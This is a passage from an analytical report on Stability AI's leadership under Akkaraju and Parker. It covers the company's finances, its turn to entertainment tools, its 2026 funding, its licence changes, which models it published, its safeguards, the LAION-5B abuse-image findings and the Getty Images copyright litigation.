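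He said more about why the suppliers agreed. He told Fortune's audience in December 2024 that they considered the company "too important to the ecosystem to fail", and that 80 percent of all the images his listeners had seen in 2023 came from Stable Diffusion. That figure cannot be right, as the estimate Brooks gave the Senate was up to 80 percent of *AI-generated* images, a far smaller number. Many developers did depend on the company's models, so the argument can still hold, but the models were already public and would have kept working if Stability AI had closed.

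At the same event Akkaraju said the company had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing", as Hays reported in *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing* (2024). The reported settlement makes this believable for overdue bills, but the claim is harder to verify for everything the company owed. Accounts of the rescue do not explain what happened to Intel's convertible note. The company has also issued convertible notes under Akkaraju, but it has not published the dates. Any outstanding in December 2024 would have counted as debt. CompTrack lists liabilities of £56 million for the British company, although much of this could be money owed to its own parent, which would not contradict him.

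Akkaraju also claimed "triple-digit growth" but declined to disclose revenue. The company had taken in less than $5 million in the first quarter of 2024. Growth of 100 percent from that rate would bring in under $40 million a year, well below its forecast computing bill for 2023. The forgiven contracts mattered so much partly because the company could not have paid for them out of sales.

### Akkaraju, Parker and Weta Digital

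Akkaraju came from the media business. He was working in music when he met Parker, who was then at Facebook and had earlier co-founded Napster, a service for sharing songs for free. They started the Screening Room, which planned to let people watch new films at home for $50 on the day they reached cinemas. James Cameron, the director of *Titanic* and *Avatar*, publicly opposed the idea, and no major studio announced a deal with the company.

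In 2020 the two men took over Weta Digital, known for its work on *The Lord of the Rings*, and Akkaraju became its chief executive. The company produced the second *Avatar* film with Cameron. Akkaraju also turned its artists' software into a product and sold it in 2021 to Unity, which makes tools for building video games. He told Fortune's conference that he and Parker then wanted to do "the AI version of what we just did".

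Akkaraju brought his approach to product design from Weta. He said he had decided which tools to build by asking directors what they wanted. He had also concluded that professionals have little use for a model that turns one line of text into a finished video, because they make the elements of a shot separately and then combine them. This view favours specialised tools with fine control, whereas Mostaque had hoped to give people in India and Thailand a general model.

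Parker's role is less clear. An executive chairman usually helps run a company as well as leading its board, but Stability AI has not published a description of his duties. According to Akkaraju, he and Parker met every employee before they invested. In the June announcement, Parker himself set out the company's commercial priorities, including custom models for large companies, production tools for studios and independent creators, and consumer applications. He was still on the board in August 2026.

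### The promises about open models

Akkaraju and Parker both promised continuity on open models when they arrived. Akkaraju said in Stability AI's announcement that the company would "continue to release the most cutting-edge open models for the community" while also meeting demand from large corporations. Parker said he was "committed to the open-source principles that Stability AI was built upon" and that the investment would pay for "open-source, open access, and open-weight models".

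These are real commitments to keep publishing models, but they are broad. Parker's list covers almost any way of making a model available, and Stable Diffusion had never met the strict definition of open source. Akkaraju did not say that the company's best model would always be open. Mostaque had already partly given up that idea in exchange for revenue. In December 2023 the company put its most advanced models behind a monthly subscription for business customers, as Nicol-Schwarz reported in *Lightspeed and Coatue back GenAI unicorn Stability AI in fresh funding round* (2024).

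Their reasons for openness differed more from his. Mostaque had argued to the Senate mainly that open models allow outside scrutiny and independence from a few suppliers. Parker spoke of the artists and developers who had extended the company's models in ingenious ways, and of how widely people used them. Parker's argument gives a company good reason to publish models as long as doing so attracts developers, while Mostaque's would apply even if it did not.

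Parker discussed the subject again with WIRED in 2025. According to International Finance, he stressed the importance of both open-source models and respect for creators and their intellectual property, and acknowledged that this might sound rich coming from someone with his past at Napster.

### From general models to tools for Hollywood

Early in his tenure, Akkaraju decided that Stability AI would stop competing with OpenAI and Google to build frontier models and would make applications instead. As International Finance notes, this freed the company from enormous computing costs. It also fits the settlement with the cloud providers, which left Stability AI with $300 million less future computing for training. At the Fortune event, Akkaraju said that some people think foundation models (also called base models) are a "race to the bottom", and that he tended to agree if they were the whole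 business. He thought the value lay in applications, but that a company had to understand and fine-tune the underlying models to make good ones.

This strategy could favour openness or work against it. If customers pay for applications and custom work, the company gives up less by publishing the underlying model, and outside developers may improve it for free. But a company that no longer tries to build the most capable models will have less to publish. Some of its best work may also be private from the start, because Akkaraju says the company fine-tunes models on clients' own data, and a film studio is unlikely to want a model trained on its unreleased material made public.

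The entertainment strategy became visible in September 2024, when Cameron joined the board. Akkaraju had approached him early that year, before there was a deal. In Stability AI's release, Akkaraju said the mission was to transform visual media by giving creators a "full stack AI pipeline", a connected set of tools for the whole production process. The company still described its open models as the most widely used of their kind, but it now presented them as an achievement and no longer as its purpose.

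Cameron told WIRED that visual effects work needs higher resolution, more repeatable results and finer control than AI models could yet offer. He also argued that artists would lose their jobs because work ran out, not because AI models replaced them. Akkaraju and Parker agree that cheaper films would mean more films and more employment. That depends on how much extra work lower costs create, and people with a stake in selling the tools have an interest in the optimistic answer.

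Stability AI was late to this market. Runway, whose researcher Patrick Esser had helped lead the work on Stable Diffusion, signed the first big deal between an AI company and a film studio, Lionsgate. Stability AI's partners came mostly from other parts of the media business. In March 2025 the British advertising group WPP invested an undisclosed sum and planned to use the company's models for images, video and audio, according to Sifted. Universal Music Group followed in October with an alliance to develop AI music tools, and Warner Music Group announced a partnership in November, as Dina reported in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* (2026). Stability AI also made a deal with the games publisher Electronic Arts. Tech.eu's *Stability AI raises $76M, with Warner and Sony investing* (2026) describes the Warner and Electronic Arts deals as plans for new models that draw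 on the partners' catalogues and intellectual property.

### The 2026 funding round

Several of these partners then became shareholders. On 25 August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced that it had raised $76 million. Universal, Warner, Sony Music Group and Electronic Arts invested for the first time, as did AMD Ventures, the investment arm of the chipmaker AMD. Coatue, Greycroft, Parker and Schmidt were among those who invested again. Coatue had left the board in 2023 because of its stake in AMD, but its co-founder Thomas Laffont now joined the board. Bryant was no longer listed as a director.

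The round brought the total raised since Akkaraju took over to $232 million, which excludes the $101 million raised in 2022. Of the $232 million, $156 million came from an earlier equity round and convertible notes, nearly twice the $80 million reported in June 2024. Stability AI did not break this down further or disclose a valuation, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has regained its 2022 valuation. Coatue had once stopped investing in the company but has invested twice under Akkaraju, which is better evidence of a recovery than the 2024 growth claim.

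Record companies have reasons to be wary of open models, since a model that has learned from their songs can't be withdrawn once its weights are public. Their investment could therefore make Stability AI more cautious about publishing weights, but it has not stopped the company so far. The same announcement promoted Stable Audio 3.0, a family of open-weight music models that the company says it trained entirely on licensed data. None of the labels has a seat on the board, and the size of their stakes is not public.

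By then the company had closed its London office and shifted its focus to the United States, with an office in Los Angeles, according to Tech.eu. It had also narrowed its aim from general technology for everyone to products for media professionals. In 2023 it said it wanted to make "foundational AI technology accessible to all", and in *Expanding Our Leadership Team* it wrote of bringing open models to consumers and businesses around the world. In August 2026 it claimed to lead the market in "purpose-built AI products" for people who work in music, games and entertainment. The company still publishes open models, but openness no longer defines its purpose.

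Akkaraju described the company in the same way on 29 September 2026, at a conference for creators at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Stability AI CEO* (Cheng, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I find it incomprehensible creating creator tools without creators." He had made almost the same point in 2024 when explaining why Cameron was on the board. He also forecast that the company's tools would be essential to making all music within a year, a new claim that TheWrap put in its headline. The forecast is very unlikely to be literally true, because many people will still make music without the tools.

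### Little on record about AI risk

Akkaraju and Parker are not known to have commented publicly on catastrophic AI risk during their time in charge, or to have given a detailed view on how governments should regulate AI or open weights. Mostaque, by contrast, had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction.

This gap in the record is little evidence of what either man believes, because interviewers have mostly asked about other things. At the Fortune event, the questions were about the company's finances, its investors and Cameron. Heikkilä interviewed Akkaraju for the Financial Times in July 2025 (*StabilityAI's Prem Akkaraju*), and a published summary lists copyright, his film background and the creative industries among the subjects. A company that makes tools for film and music may also have less reason to discuss extinction than one whose founder wanted to supply AI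 to governments. Laffont drew that distinction when he joined the board, saying that others were building "generalized AI" while Stability AI built creative tools. Mostaque had made a similar distinction to the Senate.

The chief technology officer, Basse, came closest to stating a position on safety. In *Generative AI for artists*, Basse predicted a rise in small models fine-tuned for narrow uses, even for a single task, and called this "the safest and most responsible way to deploy generative AI in the real world". The claim is reasonable for a business that runs such a model itself, because a narrow tool has fewer ways to go wrong and is easier to test. It does not apply to a model that the public can download, because somebody else can fine-tune it for a different task.

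## Licences, released models and safeguards under each leadership (2022 to 2026)

Akkaraju and Parker promised in June 2024 to keep publishing open models but did not say on what terms. Stability AI had already tightened its licences twice, and it loosened them within two weeks of the announcement.

### From OpenRAIL to the Community License

The early Stable Diffusion models came with OpenRAIL licences, which restrict what people do with a model but not how much they earn from it. A large company could build a product on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and pay nothing, as long as it avoided the listed harmful uses and passed the same restrictions on to its own users.

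The company's licensing terms changed in December 2023, while Mostaque was still in charge. Stability AI (2023) issued a non-commercial research licence dated 6 December and later applied it to Stable LM 2, a language model. People could still download the weights, but businesses needed a paid membership, launched the same month, to use them commercially. Membership cost $20 a month for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue, and larger ones had to negotiate a price.

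Stable Diffusion 3 Medium followed on 12 June 2024, under Wong and Laforte. It was free for research and private use, but commercial users on the $20 plan could make no more than 6,000 images a month. Developers disliked the cap and couldn't tell what rights the company would claim over versions they had fine-tuned. Civitai, a popular site for sharing such versions, temporarily banned the model because of this uncertainty.

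The company relented within a month. Its new Community License, dated 5 July, made commercial use free for anyone with annual revenue below $1 million and removed the cap on images (Stability AI, 2024).

Suppose two design studios want to sell images they make with a Stability AI model on their own computers. One has revenue of $900,000 a year and the other $1.1 million.

| Terms | Studio with $900,000 | Studio with $1.1 million |
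|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL (2022) | Free | Free |
| Paid membership (December 2023) | $20 a month | Negotiated price |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (June 2024) | $20 a month, up to 6,000 images | Negotiated price |
| Community License (July 2024) | Free after registering | Negotiated price, if the company agrees |

So both studios lost free use under Mostaque, and only the smaller one regained it, under Akkaraju. How much credit he deserves is uncertain, because the company had announced his appointment only ten days before the date on the new licence, and work on it may well have begun under Wong and Laforte.

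A growing business risks losing its Community License. The licence ends once the combined revenue of the business and its affiliates passes $1 million, whether or not the model earned any of it. The business must then ask for another licence, which Stability AI is free to refuse. Brooks told the Senate in 2023 that open models would free organisations from this kind of dependence on a supplier.

Read literally, the clause ends every licence under the agreement, including one for research. The company explained it more narrowly, saying that a business needs the paid licence only if it passes the threshold and also uses the models in commercial products or services. A user of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, quoted that explanation in a complaint titled *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*. The user objected to the company's talk of "core open source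 principles" because a revenue limit breaks those principles. The objection is correct, though OpenRAIL had not met the open source definition either.

Stability AI sets licence thresholds by usage as well as revenue. Another of its licences, published on Hugging Face, requires a business to get a commercial licence once it has more than 100,000 monthly users or makes more than a million requests to the model in a month.

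Stability AI also applied the looser terms to at least one older model. Stable Audio Open, which generates short sounds, came out in the summer of 2024 for non-commercial use only, according to *Audio Generation Clear of Copyrights*. Stability AI's current description of the model, *Stable Audio Open 1.0*, lists the Community License.

### Which models the company published

Every leadership published some models and kept others on its own computers.

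| Leadership | Main models with published weights | Main models without |
|---|---|---|
| Mostaque (to March 2024) | Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL; StableLM; Stable Video Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 1.6; the first Stable Audio |
| Wong and Laforte (March to June 2024) | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium; Stable Audio Open | Larger Stable Diffusion 3 models; Stable Audio 2.0 |
| Akkaraju (from June 2024) | Stable Diffusion 3.5; Stable Video 4D 2.0; Stable Audio Open Small; three Stable Audio 3.0 models | Stable Audio 2.5; Stable Audio 3.0 Large |

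Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion 1.6 to paying developers in about November 2023 but never published its weights. The company had therefore withheld a model's weights before Akkaraju became chief executive.

The bigger change under Akkaraju is that Stability AI seems to have released no new open image model since Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024. In 2025 the company announced that it had worked with Nvidia to make the 3.5 models run twice as fast and use 40 percent less memory on some graphics cards. Two years is a long gap for the product that made the company famous, and it fits Akkaraju's decision to stop competing on general models.

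Stability AI released Stable Audio 3.0 on 20 May 2026 as a family of four models, three of them open, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*. The largest, which is not open, has 2.7 billion parameters, about twice as many as the next largest. Customers can use it through the company's hosted service, and large businesses can pay to run it themselves, according to eWeek's *Stability AI Releases Stable Audio 3.0 for Longer AI Songs*.

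The open versions are still useful. The technical paper *Stable Audio 3* (2026) describes models that make instrumental music and sound effects, edit existing recordings and produce pieces up to six minutes and 20 seconds long. The small model runs on a laptop's ordinary processor, and the medium one needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. In the paper's tests, these models beat earlier open models on music and sound effects.

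The company accurately describes the training data as "fully licensed", but the term covers two kinds of licence. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that the medium and large models were trained on music licensed from AudioSparx, a commercial library, and on recordings from Freesound, a site where people share recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on certain conditions. The tutorial notes that Creative Commons licences deal with copyright and do not guarantee that all other rights are clear. For example, a person whose voice is on a recording may never have agreed to its use.

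Stability AI took this approach to data before Akkaraju's leadership. Stable Audio 2.0, released in April 2024, was trained on a commercial music library. Stable Audio Open was trained on 486,492 recordings, nearly all from Freesound, under licences that allow reuse.

### Safeguards before and after a download

Brooks described four safeguards to the Senate in late 2023. The first included filtering the training data, and the company's filtering varied between versions.

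The published descriptions of Stable Diffusion 1 warned that its training data, taken from LAION-5B, contained adult material. For version 2.0, the company used an automatic detector to remove images likely to be unsafe, with a threshold it called conservative. It loosened the filter about two weeks later, in version 2.1, after users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people. The descriptions of Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, no longer explained the training or mentioned adult, violent or sexual content in the data. This is hard to reconcile with Brooks's assurance that the company disclosed known risks and limitations in standard formats, and with the argument that open models let outsiders see how AI works. Outsiders could still test the XL weights, but they knew less about how those weights had been trained.

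Brooks said the company marked images from its hosted services with provenance metadata and invisible watermarks that software can detect. The company could also respond to problems on those services. During its court case with Getty Images, for example, it blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced copies of its pictures, and Getty then dropped that part of its claim.

Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filters, the watermark and the metadata. Without the watermark and metadata, the platforms that are supposed to spot AI-made images lose their easiest way to do so. The remaining safeguards are the filtered training data, general law and any detectors that don't rely on such marks. For version 2, the company advised against using the weights in products "without additional safety mechanisms", which in practice left whoever downloaded them to add those mechanisms.

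### The abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, weeks after Brooks told the Senate that the company filtered unsafe content from its training data, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of LAION-5B. The dataset consists of 5.85 billion captioned web links to images, not the images themselves. Thiel used LAION's safety scores to pick out the links most likely to lead to illegal material. He then compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known child sexual abuse images, and searched for others that closely resembled the matches. Child protection organisations checked the results so he did not have to view the images.

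Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and the fingerprints could only match images the authorities already knew about. LAION took the dataset offline, although fewer than one in a million of its entries were suspected. A larger concern is that a model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images.

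Stability AI replied that the study concerned LAION-5B as a whole, while its own models were trained on a filtered subset and then fine-tuned to reduce any remaining problems. This answer is reasonable for version 2, whose description mentions a filter for unsafe images, but weaker for version 1, whose description warned of adult material and mentioned no such filter. LAION was also more than an outside supplier, since Stability AI had given it access to computing around the time LAION published the dataset.

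### Commitments on safety

Brooks told the Senate that the company had signed two sets of promises, and the lists of signatories confirm this. The company and seven others joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023. These covered testing before release, marking AI-made content and protecting the weights of unreleased models, which a developer of open models could accept without changing its practice. In October the company joined the British government's joint statement on tackling child sexual abuse in the age of AI.

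In April 2024, under Wong and Laforte, the company signed child-safety principles written by two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, alongside Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. The signatories agreed to remove abuse material from training data and to check models for child-safety risks before releasing them. The pre-release check matters for open models because it is the last one the developer controls.

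Stability AI was not among the 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Those commitments concerned the most capable models, which Stability AI did not make, so its absence means little. The company was also missing from the first list of signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in August 2025. That code applied more widely, but signing was optional.

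The clearest change under Akkaraju is a stricter rule for users. The acceptable-use policy that took effect on 31 July 2025 bans sexually explicit content, whereas OpenRAIL forbade the exploitation of minors but not pornography in general. The Community License binds people who download models to the policy, as well as customers of the hosted services, though the company can easily enforce it only on those customers.

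### Getty Images and the weights

The photo-licensing company Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 for training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission. Stability AI admitted that it had used at least some of them and that one part of LAION-5B contained links to about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites. But Getty found no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain and dropped its training claim during the trial, so the court never decided whether such training is lawful.

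In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice decided whether Stable Diffusion's weights themselves broke copyright law. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of somebody's work, and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because making the weights in Britain would have infringed its rights. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a purely electronic object can be an infringing copy. But she held that it must at some point have contained a copy, and both sides agreed that the weights did not store Getty's pictures, so the claim failed.

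This part of the ruling favours open models, but it rests on what the two sides agreed. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that neither side fully developed the arguments about memorisation, where a model can reproduce a picture because it was trained on it so many times. A future claimant with better evidence of memorisation might get a different ruling.

The judge also found that, if she was wrong about the law, each download to a computer in Britain would count as an import. There may have been millions of these downloads. Using DreamStudio, the company's hosted service, would not count, because its servers were abroad and users never received the weights. If Getty wins its appeal, this part of British law will create a risk for published models but not hosted ones, which would give Stability AI a legal reason to publish less.

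Getty won a small part of its case because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with imitations of the Getty or iStock watermark, which infringed its trade marks. The judge called these findings "historic and extremely limited in scope", and she found no evidence that a British user had produced such watermarks with Stable Diffusion XL or 1.6. She held Stability AI responsible for the watermarks, rather than the user who typed the prompt. For version 1, the company was responsible only for images made through its hosted services, because others had distributed the weights on their own pages. Its responsibility for version 2 was not limited in this way, so a developer can be liable for what its model produces after someone downloads it. The law firm Paul, Weiss suggests that a better filter for the Getty watermark might have spared the company any liability.

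Both sides claimed victory. Stability AI said that the judgment "ultimately resolves the copyright concerns that were the core issue", according to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025). Getty Images welcomed the ruling on responsibility for trade marks and urged governments to make AI developers more open about their training data. The company's statement was premature, because in December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on copyright. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. She said the copyright question could have "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software, Tobitt (2025) reported. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gave November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing,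 and the court appears not to have issued a decision by early December.

Whether the training itself was lawful is for the American courts to decide. Getty withdrew its first American case, in Delaware, and filed again in Northern California, where the case was at the pre-trial stage when Mills & Reeve described it. A group of artists led by Sarah Andersen has been suing Stability AI and other companies in the same district since January 2023. In August 2024 the judge let their main copyright claims proceed, including the argument that the model itself contains copies of their work. The London court later rejected that argument on the evidence in its own case. Also in California, Evox Productions accuses Stability AI, Runway and the art website DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its car photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

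The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks* connects the company's emphasis on licensed music to copyright rulings of this kind. The rulings may explain why Stability AI now advertises its use of licensed music so heavily, but not why it began using licensed recordings, since it did so before the Getty trial. The company has not yet published an open image model trained only on licensed pictures, however, and Brooks told the Senate in 2023 that training on protected works was fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission.
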